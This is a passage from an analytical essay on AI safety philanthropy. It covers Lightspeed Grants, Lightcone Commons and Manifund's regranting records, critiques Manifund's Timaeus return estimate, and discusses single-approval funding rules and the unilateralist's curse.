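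Staff time was the larger expense. Habryka estimated that the round took Lightcone's staff about eight months of work, much of it his own. He took no salary, but thought an extra year of his time was worth around $700,000 to the organization. He concluded that Lightcone couldn't keep running such rounds without roughly $500,000 a year to pay for them, about 5 percent of what Lightspeed gave away.

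A short form saves applicants time partly by leaving more of the work to the funder. If Habryka's estimate of one or two hours per application was accurate, the 600 applications took between 600 and 1,200 hours to write. Eight months of full-time work is roughly 1,300 hours, not counting the evaluators' time. This seems like a good trade, even though someone has to pay for the staff, because a long form takes time from every applicant and five in six of them got nothing.

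Lightcone struggled to find anyone who would. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy told Lightcone it would fund only its work on LessWrong, and that this support also ended soon afterwards. The foundation's own record shows slightly broader support. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates the award to October, about two months after Lightspeed made its main decisions. SFF's panel recommended $410,000 for Lightcone in its 2023 round, but that was for the organization as a whole.

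Open Philanthropy may simply have thought LessWrong was the best thing Lightcone did, and there's no need to suspect it of wanting to stop a rival. But the field's largest funder can affect whether other grantmaking programs survive even if it has no role in their grants, because a donor like Tallinn may give millions to projects while the staff who choose them still need someone to pay their salaries.

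In May 2024 FTX's managers sued Lightcone. Habryka said being sued didn't combine well with distributing millions of dollars. He remained interested in another round, but Lightspeed never ran one.

### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone started a larger program along the same lines under a new name, Lightcone Commons. Habryka announced it in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), with applications due by August 23, recommendations promised for about October 23, and a new round every three months. The program had settled the first round's grants by November, and the second round should finish in January 2027.

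Donors who use the new program pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, with 2 percent going to the evaluators they rely on and 3 percent to the platform. Habryka estimated that Lightspeed would have needed the same total percentage. If donors give $20 million in a round, the platform receives $600,000, which is more than the $500,000 that Lightspeed lacked for a year. Very large donors pay a lower rate, which will reduce the platform's share somewhat.

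Unlike Lightspeed's flat fee, paying evaluators a percentage lets them earn more by attracting donors. This might tempt them to write what donors like to read, or to recommend spending money that would be better saved. Donors at Lightcone Commons can at least compare evaluators' reasoning before they commit any money, and can give elsewhere.

Habryka expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. His tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and its spinoff, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, offered about $2 million each. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about 60 percent of the total. This is still a wider group of donors than Lightspeed had, and the program would continue at a smaller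 size if one of them left.

Lightcone Commons dropped several of SFF's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get a full hearing, evaluators can skip applications and meetings, and no donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both programs, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) why some of these changes appealed to him. SFF's 2026 panel had over 200 applications left after screening, and recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application if they held no meetings. Mowshowitz spent much longer and still thought the process was breaking down. Letting evaluators specialize should help, but an unusual project could go unread if no evaluator considers its subject theirs.

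So far the successor is slower than Lightspeed was. Its first applicants had to wait two months after the deadline, and a commenter calculated that the wait could be up to five months with quarterly rounds. Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks, and to let individuals with their own budgets make faster grants in between.

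It may also be harder to track than SFF, which publishes a table after each round. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, donors choose whether to make their grants public, and evaluators choose whether to publish their rankings and the portion of each recommendation that donors funded.

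## Manifund: regranting in public since 2023

Manifund publishes each proposal, the grant amount, and the regrantor's name and reasons. It refers people with confidential projects to other funders. Lightcone Commons, by contrast, lets donors keep their grants private.

Manifund began in early 2023 as an offshoot of Manifold Markets, a prediction market company that had received $1 million through the Future Fund's regranting program. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public dashboard, lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects up to mid-2026, worth $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, compared with $185,000 at the Future Fund.

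That is very little money for this field. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice as much on an average day in August 2026. So Manifund's regrantors can only make much difference by finding projects that others miss or would find later.

### One grant from proposal to payment

In 2024 Gavin Leech, founder of the research firm Arb, wanted to update his survey of who was working on what in AI safety. He posted a proposal on Manifund's site, where anyone can post one, asking for at least $8,000, or up to about $17,600 for a fuller version.

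Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and had a Manifund budget, gave Leech the minimum that October. His reasons appear in Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* (2024). He thought such lists help newcomers by collecting the areas worth thinking about, and Leech had convinced him that enough people read the previous edition to justify an update. Ryan Kidd, who runs the mentoring program MATS, also contributed, bringing the regrantors' total to $9,000.

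Manifund's staff then check that a grant is legal and fits the organization's charitable purpose. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to its regrantors most of the time. Once the staff approve a grant, the money goes to the grantee's account on the site, and the grantee withdraws it. According to Manifund (2025), urgent grants reach the grantee's bank less than a week after a regrantor recommends them.

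The public proposal also attracted other donors. Matt Putz, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, noticed it in a forum post by Manifund, and the foundation added $5,000. According to *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson 2025), a review of past grants by a new Manifund staff member, other donors gave $12,000 through the site. Manifund has since written that Coefficient Giving funded "the rest", which overstates the foundation's contribution.

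Leech wrote in the closing report for *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* that the survey came out on December 29, roughly on time, and that all the money went on salaries. He had dropped a polished version for policy readers after comments from funders, and he kept the surplus for the 2025 edition. The survey got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous one. Richardson would still have made the grant knowing this, but reports that Nanda was less sure it had been particularly good.

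That is an unusually full record for a $9,000 grant. Manifund also runs *Trace*, a database that collects records of AI safety grants from public sources so that funders can see what others are funding.

This openness reduces applicants' privacy. Commenters on the 2023 launch post pointed out that some proposals contained private details, such as medical expenses, and that applicants with rare names would be much easier to find through a search engine than those with common ones. Chen replied that he would ideally keep almost nothing private, but he put the chance of changing this approach within a year at about 30 percent.

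Publicity affects regrantors too. Joel Becker, who joined in 2023 and became one of the most active regrantors, writes about this effect in *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*. He had treated his own donations more like a hobby. With a regranting budget, he felt responsible for whether projects happened, and he didn't want to look stupid in front of his professional peers. Fear of embarrassment should make people more careful, but it can also steer them towards projects their peers already respect.

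### Who paid for the budgets

Manifund publishes much more about its grants than about the donors behind them.

| Round | Money for regranting | Regrantors | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.9M | 14 at launch | An anonymous donor ($1.5M) and SFF (about $0.4M) |
| 2024 | $1.5M to $1.6M | 6 | None named |
| 2025 | At least $2.25M raised | 10 announced at first | None named |
| 2026 | $2M to $5M sought | 10 to 35 planned | AI company employees asked to pay part |

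The 2023 sources come from Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund. It also held $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund for a different program, but intended to use the other two donations for regrants. SFF's money was unrestricted, and Manifund chose to spend it on regrants.

According to Manifund, the anonymous donor also nominated the regrantors who got $400,000 each, while Manifund's own team chose those who got $50,000. Tallinn has a similar influence at SFF. Regrantors don't need the donor's consent for each grant, but a few people still decide who becomes a regrantor.

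Manifund's application for operating money, *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App* (2024), mentions a second round of $1.5 million for 2024. Manifund later put the amount at about $1.6 million for six people: Nanda, Kidd, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

Neither document names a donor for that round, so they don't confirm that Open Philanthropy paid for it. If it did, the regrantors still made their own judgments, but they were spending the dominant funder's money.

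Manifund doesn't name donors in its announcement for 2025 either, but it warns regrantors that the donors "aren't excited to funge against OpenPhil dollars", meaning they don't want to pay for something Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded.

### Choosing and rewarding regrantors

The Future Fund paid its regrantors, but Manifund's were volunteers when the program launched. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. Manifund rewards good regrantors mainly with bigger budgets. In the program's first weeks, Manifund announced in *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* that it was giving an extra $50,000 each to Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, because it liked their first grants.

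Manifund wants regrantors with good taste, time to look for projects, and contacts that other funders lack, but the original group was less varied than that aim suggests. A commenter, Gideon, argued that regrantors who know the same people will find the same projects, and noted that the list seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America, but that this had basically no effect on what he funded. He thought knowledge of different opportunities mattered more. Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's founding engineer, agreed that the group was too concentrated in the United States, especially around San Francisco.

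Weinberg herself had a $50,000 budget and was married to Chen. An anonymous commenter asked whether Manifund was giving privileges to friends. Chen answered that the two of them needed to make real grants to build a good site for regrantors, and that their main donor knew about the arrangement. Weinberg wrote that she had been uncomfortable with the idea and wouldn't have been hired as a grantmaker elsewhere, but that making grants had led her to fix many small problems with the site. Other commenters thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Weinberg was later one of the four people who funded Timaeus, the grant Manifund is now proudest of.

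Manifund tested much smaller budgets in early 2024. It accepted all but two applicants, giving 24 people $500 each to invest in charitable projects on its site. The volunteers left thoughtful comments and helped allocate about $17,000. But very small budgets bring back some of the committee work that regranting is supposed to avoid. Most projects needed more than $500, so a volunteer who liked one had to persuade others to join in.

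### Where the 2025 money went

The 2025 round ran from April 2025 to June 2026, and its 146 grants came to just under $2 million. The dashboard rounds the amounts, so the totals below are approximate.

| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 | 43% |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 54 | $881,000 | 44% |
| Under $10,000 | 82 | $257,000 | 13% |

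Half of the grants were under about $6,500. But several regrantors often backed the same project, so the money was more concentrated by project than by grant. The eight largest projects received about $1.11 million, or 56 percent of the total, and the other 80 shared about $870,000.

| Project | What it does | Regrantors | Regranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | 5 | $365,000 |
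| Lyptus Research | A new safety research group in Sydney | 1 | $150,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven | 4 | $135,000 |
| Apart Research | Research projects that bring new people into the field | 4 | $115,000 |
| A feature film | A cautionary tale about humans gradually losing power to AI | 2 | $100,000 |
| AI Digest | Interactive explainers and demonstrations | 4 | $97,000 |
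| Acausal research | How AI systems should deal with agents they can reason about but not affect | 3 | $80,000 |
| Asterisk fellowship | Training for people who blog about AI | 2 | $70,000 |

Forethought got 18 percent of the money. Nanda asked it to apply and gave $200,000. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had opened up new areas for his research. Alexandra Bates gave $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000.

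Richardson treats support from several regrantors as extra evidence that a project is good, but that evidence would be stronger if they had judged the project independently. All five grants to Forethought were made in February 2026, on a site where regrantors can read each other's reasons. Manifund describes regrantors adding money to Timaeus based on Hubinger's endorsement. When five regrantors fund a project, then, four of them may be relying on research done by the fifth.

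The small grants went to very different recipients. Kidd paid $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo, $900 for a student to present interpretability work at the NeurIPS conference, and $502 for a researcher's trip from China to a conference on AI control. Becker gave $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety.

This part of the program depended heavily on two people. Kidd made 38 of the 146 grants and Chen made 30, which together is almost half of the grants but only about 15 percent of the money. Nanda and Becker directed about 40 percent of the money, mostly in larger grants. Bates gave her whole $100,000 to Forethought and Lightcone. If Kidd and Chen stopped, most of the money would still be given out, but a newcomer who needed $1,000 would have far fewer people to ask.

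Lisa Thiergart, Tamay Besiroglu and Aidan O'Gara, three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025, made none of the 146 grants. O'Gara already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, and Manifund had been keen to have him because he could use a Manifund budget for grants too small or too risky for Longview. Perhaps the three never took up their budgets. When a critic complained that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive, Manifund agreed that they were less active than it would like.

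Some grants reflect personal tastes that a committee might have overruled. Leech, by then a regrantor, put $97,000 into the feature film, more than half of what he gave in total. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave $40,000 for research on acausal interactions after asking several people he trusted about the team. He gave another $40,000 for a theoretical project on AI systems' world-models. Regrantors also supported a musical about AI safety and a TikTok channel.

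The largest grants are harder to reconcile with Manifund's own advice, which tells regrantors that an organization that has raised over $1 million should already be known to big funders and is usually a less interesting choice. Lightcone was far past that point, since SFF had just recommended $1.31 million for it. The regrantors reasonably replied that many of the usual funders wouldn't support it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, though he admitted he had hoped to fund individuals who study whether AI systems scheme against their developers.

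### The 53-fold return

Manifund's case for regranting rests mostly on a few early successes, especially Timaeus. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and colleagues $143,200 for a planned six-month project to study whether singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, could explain how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. The team looked in particular for phase transitions, points at which that structure changes abruptly.

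Hubinger gave the most. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about him than a stranger could learn from a proposal. Donors who trusted Hubinger's judgment could in effect use this private knowledge, which is one of the main arguments for regranting. Hoogland also benefited from having had a mentor with a regranting budget.

The project became an organization, Timaeus, which published a series of papers and in 2026 merged into Resolution, the new alignment group with $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats donors as if they had bought shares in a startup, and works out their return in four steps:

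1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from SFF.
2. About half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, but Manifund cautiously gives Timaeus credit for 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million.
3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of about 53 times.
4. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,200 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in all its years.

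This treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of itself every year. If it sold a fifth for $599,700 in 2023 and a fifth for $32 million in 2026, the price of a share rose 53-fold.

But startups usually issue new shares in each round, which shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had issued a fifth of its shares to new donors in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The answer also depends heavily on the other assumptions.

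| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| As Manifund published it | 53 times | $7.6M |
| Later donors dilute the stake by a fifth a year | 27 times | $3.9M |
| Timaeus gets 10 percent of the credit | 27 times | $3.8M |
| Timaeus gets 50 percent of the credit | 133 times | $19.1M |
| Timaeus raised another $200,000 in 2023 | 40 times | $5.7M |
| Valued by Coefficient's 2025 grants instead | 6 times | $0.8M |

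The last row uses the $2 million and $1.5 million that Manifund says Coefficient gave Timaeus in 2025. Those figures may be too high, since Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* quotes a record of two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025. Either way, nearly all of the 53-fold return comes from a single grant in 2026.

Timaeus may have received more money in 2023 than Manifund's calculation counts, because Lightspeed Grants also recommended money for it that year. The calculation doesn't mention Lightspeed, but its SFF figure may already include the Lightspeed grant, since SFF handled the payments for both programs.

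Hoogland says the Manifund regrant was the first research money his team, Timaeus, received, and that it let them start months sooner. But Lightspeed made its main decisions in August 2023, the same month as the regrant, and SFF followed that autumn. If Lightspeed's offer came with those first decisions, Timaeus might have waited only a few weeks without Manifund, though Hoogland knows his own finances best. He believes the early public endorsement helped him with SFF, and it probably did, but Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway.

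A grant also can't be used like a share price, which reflects the profits investors expect from a company. The $160 million shows how much Coefficient thought Resolution could usefully spend. It doesn't show that the research will make AI safer, and six months after the merger it would be too early to tell.

This measure is even odder for a program meant to spread decisions beyond one foundation, because a regrantor does best by backing whatever Coefficient will later back on a huge scale. A group Coefficient would never support scores zero, even if Coefficient is wrong about it. The calculation can therefore measure whether regrantors find projects before the dominant funder does, but not whether they correct its mistakes.

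A commenter on Manifund's post proposed building this kind of reward into the system. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, then $50,000 of the larger grant would repay the small funder. Some people who recommend grants for SFF hold back when they expect Coefficient to pay, and the proposal would fix that. But it would also give every small funder a direct financial reason to guess what Coefficient likes.

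Manifund has tried to create markets in which investors buy a share in a charitable project and donors later buy it from them if the project succeeds. By spring 2024 it had run several and was losing enthusiasm. Few investors took part, and Manifund hadn't found a case in which the market led to better funding decisions.

### The other successes

Manifund (2026) lists five more successes in its appeal for new donors. Manifund used an AI tool, Claude Cowork, to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and the appeal includes six of the top eight. Those six total about $740,000, or roughly 15 percent of everything the regrantors have given. Picking winners afterwards is reasonable when a program expects a few big hits, but the cost of finding them includes the other 85 percent.

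The smallest of the six grants is among the most convincing successes. Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was looking for jobs in October 2023. Becker thought it "preposterous" that such an expert was hesitating to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models, and paid $7,200 for five weeks of his time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and evaluated the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He already had good contacts at AI companies and might have ended up in the same place without it, but a grant that small didn't need to change much to be worthwhile. Manifund names Macroscopic and Longview as his later funders, so this success also doesn't depend on Coefficient's approval.

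Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023, when it was a game about interpreting neural networks. It later became a set of research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Because the plan changed, Chen and Abramovitch deserve credit more for backing a capable developer cheaply than for judging the idea. Also in July 2023, regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000 for six months of work. He released a widely used software library, started working with Neuronpedia and now leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

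ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, had been running part-time on about $35,000 a year. Becker and Hubinger gave it about $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024, its first outside funding. Becker argued that philanthropists avoided China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. ChinaTalk covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it, and now has five full-time staff. Its subscribers roughly doubled to 51,000 by early 2025. Some of that growth would have come without the grant, because interest in Chinese AI was rising quickly. But doubling the budget must have made it easier to keep up with that interest.

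The WMDP benchmark is a set of about 3,600 questions that test whether an AI model has knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. In January 2024 Hendrycks gave $190,000 to pay the consultants who wrote the questions, and the benchmark became a standard one. But Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and was close to the project, so the grant is a weak example of a regrantor finding people he didn't already know.

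Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is the weakest of the six cases. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 in late 2023, but Open Philanthropy and SFF had already supplied about $2 million. Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting, but estimates a tenfold return because Apollo's new company raised perhaps $20 million from investors in 2026.

Chen remembers regrantors waiting for one another to fund both Apollo and Timaeus. Everyone thought the groups were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget should pay. Individual budgets don't end the waiting that Habryka complained about among foundations, and they may even encourage it, because each regrantor has so little to spend.

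### Grants that Manifund thought were poor fits

In 2025, Richardson also reviewed three regrants that he considered worse uses of the program. Funders rarely do this by name. Chen added that he was grateful for the grants and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. He objected because these groups could have raised the money elsewhere.

Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so the public record contained very little about what the money would buy. Epoch already had large grants from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Richardson also worried that a benchmark could speed up AI development by giving companies something to train on. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems.

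Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a new online magazine that his own organization, CAIS, was launching with him as editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the magazine, but argued that donors who admire CAIS can simply give to CAIS, and that they give Hendrycks a regranting budget to benefit from his judgment of other people's work. Hendrycks objected that the magazine was only weeks old, and that his grant to WMDP was a better example because it had similar characteristics and had had more time to prove itself. His point is fair and slightly awkward for Manifund, because both projects were close to him, yet WMDP made the list of best grants and AI Frontiers made the list of poor fits.

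The third grant was $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management in France. Richardson thought its inexperienced leaders might be expanding too fast. Gleave stood by the grant because SaferAI was one of very few effective policy groups in the European Union and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. This looks like one of the better uses of the program if the aim is to support good work that the dominant funder can't.

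Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large, go to established groups, and each come from a single, extremely busy regrantor. The three grants totaled $550,000, and all three regrantors were among the six chosen for 2024. Manifund responded by giving smaller budgets to more people in 2025. This seems to have worked only partly, since regrantors still gave $365,000 to Forethought and $150,000 to Lyptus, though Lyptus was an early-stage group.

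### Budgets paid for by AI company employees

For 2026, Manifund wants at least $2 million, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to about 15 people who have done well before and $50,000 each to 20 more. It charges large donors an additional 5 percent to cover its own costs.

Several of Manifund's favorite regrantors work at AI companies, whose shares have become much easier to sell. Manifund plans to ask these regrantors to pay for part of their own budgets, and has piloted this with a small grants program run by the researcher Leo Gao. People who want to make all the decisions themselves can join as "self-funded" regrantors with at least $50,000.

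Such donors could give without Manifund, but it offers practical help. Many wealthy people hold charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay only registered charities. Manifund can take money from these funds and pass it to individuals, new groups and companies. It handles the contracts and payments, and can arrange loans or investments, with any proceeds going back to the regrantor's account. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has lent $400,000 through Manifund to the research lab Ink & Switch.

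Manifund (2026) published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, some of whom hadn't yet agreed. Six work at Anthropic, including Hubinger, Perez, Becker and Avital Balwit, the company's chief of staff. Only one person is listed under the heading for people with unusual networks, and Manifund admits it could use more. In 2025 it mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers, but it now hopes to include staff from Coefficient and Longview, who could make grants that are too small or too strange for their employers.

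None of these posts gives an amount raised for 2026. The list of names still uses the words "if we raise $2m".

Manifund's conflict-of-interest rules set a higher bar for grants to a regrantor's own projects and generally forbid regrantors to pay themselves a salary. They weren't written for the broader conflict of an Anthropic employee who holds a lot of Anthropic stock. Some of the groups asking for money test Anthropic's models, lobby for laws that would restrict the company, or campaign for it to stop. An employee may sincerely think such work is misguided, but nobody, including the employee, could be sure that the stock didn't influence that judgment.

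Hubinger and Tristan Hume, both at Anthropic, helped to fund Apollo, which has tested models for Anthropic before their release. An evaluator that relies for funding on staff at the companies it evaluates has one more reason to hold back criticism. There's no sign that the grants softened Apollo's findings, and employees who know the technology may be the best people to spot a good evaluator.

Disclosure helps somewhat. Regrantors often state their conflicts of interest publicly, and Kidd once funded only part of a proposal, partly to limit the effect of his own ties to other AI safety groups. Outsiders can see which groups an Anthropic employee funded, but it's much harder to see which ones the employee decided not to fund. Publishing every grant might even make the problem worse, because it takes some courage to publicly support a critic of one's employer.

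Self-funding also removes one of the advantages that Manifund claims for regranting, which is that a donor can give more money to regrantors who choose well and less to those who don't, as Manifund did for Hubinger and Abramovitch. But self-funded regrantors don't need to please a donor, so they can back a project that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Manifund's staff all dislike.

The money would come from outside Good Ventures, but it would be exposed to the crash in AI shares that Stan worries about. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (October 2026), Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 percent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so they might not be able to fill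 the gap.

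## When one judge's approval is enough: theory and trials

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the FTX Future Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund all let one enthusiastic judge fund a project the others would have passed over. The strict form of this is a single-approval rule, under which one judge's yes is enough. Manifund comes closest, because it strongly defers to its regrantors. The Future Fund's staff screened every regrant, and SFF's recommenders depend on speculators for most of their applications and on Tallinn for their budgets. SFF publishes amounts by track, not by person, so outsiders can't count how many of its grants had only one supporter.

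The case for a single-approval rule depends on how often judges are wrong, how serious their mistakes are, and whether they all misjudge the same projects.

### Two kinds of mistake

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organizing people who choose projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", each person can approve a project alone, so a project that one person rejects can go to another. In a "hierarchy", a project needs everyone's approval. A polyarchy rejects fewer good projects but accepts more bad ones.

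Suppose three judges each approve a good project half the time and a bad one a tenth of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under a single-approval rule, a good project goes unfunded only if all three reject it, which happens 12.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The last column of the table applies each rule to 100 applications, of which 20 are good.

| Votes needed | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Approved from 20 good and 80 bad |
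|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 87.5% | 27.1% | 17.5 good, 21.7 bad |
| Two of three | 50% | 2.8% | 10 good, 2.2 bad |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.1% | 2.5 good, 0.1 bad |

Compared with a majority vote, the single-approval rule adds 7.5 good projects and about 19 bad ones. That's worthwhile if the benefit of a good project is at least 2.6 times the loss from a bad one. Many AI safety funders would accept that tradeoff, because they expect a few big successes to matter more than all the rest.

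But this assumes the funder can pay for all 39 approved projects. If it can afford only 12 and can't tell which approved projects are good, it funds about five good ones under the single-approval rule and almost ten under a majority vote. The single-approval rule therefore suited SFF in 2021, when recommenders had more money than they wanted to spend, better than it suited Lightspeed, which could pay for about one request in six.

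The single-approval rule also doesn't save reading. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees to the comparison and counted the cost of evaluating projects. In the example, if the judges read in turn and stop once the result is certain, the single-approval rule takes about 250 readings and unanimity about 125, because most applications are bad and a single rejection settles the result under unanimity. Regranting does take little reading, but that is because most regrantors never look at most projects.

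The rule makes a difference only when judges disagree. If the three judges always agree, half of the good projects and a tenth of the bad ones pass under any of these rules. If they share one opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise, requiring only one approval lets through 69 percent of good projects and 19 percent of bad ones. Regrantors who socialize together and read each other's reasons are somewhere between full agreement and full independence, but nobody has measured where.

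More judges aren't always better. If SFF's twelve recommenders in 2025 had each judged independently with these error rates, 72 percent of bad projects would have had at least one supporter. Limited budgets and discussion make the real figure lower, but with that many judges, each one needs to be much stricter.

When all the judges have the same kind of information, a majority vote makes better use of it than requiring only one approval, even if the judges become stricter under the one-approval rule. Suppose the three judges raise their standards until only about 3 percent of bad projects get a judge's approval, roughly the share that would pass a majority vote. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, 38 percent of good projects pass, compared with 50 percent under the majority vote.

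The single-approval rule does better when the judges know different things. Suppose each project falls within only one judge's subject, and each judge approves 80 percent of the good projects and 5 percent of the bad ones in their own subject and nothing outside it. Requiring one approval then funds 80 percent of good projects, while requiring a majority funds nothing. This is the best argument for regranting, and Hubinger's grant to Hoogland, whom he had mentored, is an example. It also supports letting judges skip applications, as Lightcone Commons does, because approvals from judges who don't know the subject carry little information.

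### When a bad project does harm

So far we have assumed that a bad project only wastes money. But some also harm others, which makes it dangerous to let the most optimistic judge decide alone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

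Their model gives a project a true value *V*, and each judge estimates *V* with some random error. If *p* is the chance that one judge mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* independent judges does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 percent. The chance that someone goes ahead is about 50 percent with four judges and 87 percent with twelve. This can happen even if no judge is selfish or biased. The same thing happens at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less.

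Some AI safety projects are like this. Richardson worried that the benchmark Aschenbrenner funded could speed up AI development, and SFF's 2021 panel disagreed about whether Ought's research tool would do harm. A clumsy political campaign could also make lawmakers less willing to listen to the next one.

One remedy is for each judge to be more cautious when there are more judges. In a version of the model where project values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a judge should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if one other person could act, and above 1 if three others could. A judge acting alone needs only an estimate above zero.

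The adjustment makes sense only if the other judges have looked at the project. When a Future Fund regrantor found Braden Leach's paper on biological weapons and offered to fund him, probably nobody else had considered doing so, so their silence was no evidence against funding him. If ten funders have turned an applicant down, their rejections are some evidence against the project. A regrantor can learn a lot by asking where else someone has applied and what the answer was.

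Another remedy is a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in the model. But it would also reject most projects that only one judge supports, which are the ones regranting is supposed to help. It works only if the voters think for themselves. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, imagined a population in which 90 percent take their opinions from one guru, so a majority vote would reflect only the guru's opinion.

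The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have mostly helped. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It adds that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of new ideas already hold people back. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it isn't clear that following their principle would have made history go better, though they suspect people remember the successes more easily than the failures.

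Heroes of this kind are weak evidence about grants, but the point about existing restraints applies to grants fairly well. A project that needs money already has to persuade a funder, and most funders turn down most proposals. In a field where one foundation supplies over half the money, unusual projects are probably too rare. We can't infer much from this about projects that could do serious and permanent harm, where one mistake might outweigh many good grants.

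### Checking for harm separately

Someone who wants both bold grants and protection from disasters can have different people judge a project's promise and its risks. One commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a post about effective altruism's funders, suggested that a central team remove clearly bad projects and individuals choose among the rest. The Future Fund did much the same with its regrants.

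In the example with three judges, suppose the funder adds a checker who blocks 80 percent of the bad projects and mistakenly blocks 5 percent of the good ones. If a project needs only one judge's approval and no veto from the checker, 83 percent of good projects and 5.4 percent of bad ones pass. A majority vote lets through fewer bad projects (2.8 percent) but loses half of the good ones. Adding the checker looks worthwhile, as long as the checker doesn't share the enthusiast's blind spots and is willing to say no to a respected expert. Manifund defers strongly to its regrantors, so it is less certain that its staff would say no.

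Giving everyone a veto would go too far the other way. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when anyone can block a project. By their formula, if five people each had a veto, at least one of them would wrongly block a project worth +1 about 58 percent of the time. Having one checker, or a vote on whether to block, avoids most of these mistakes.

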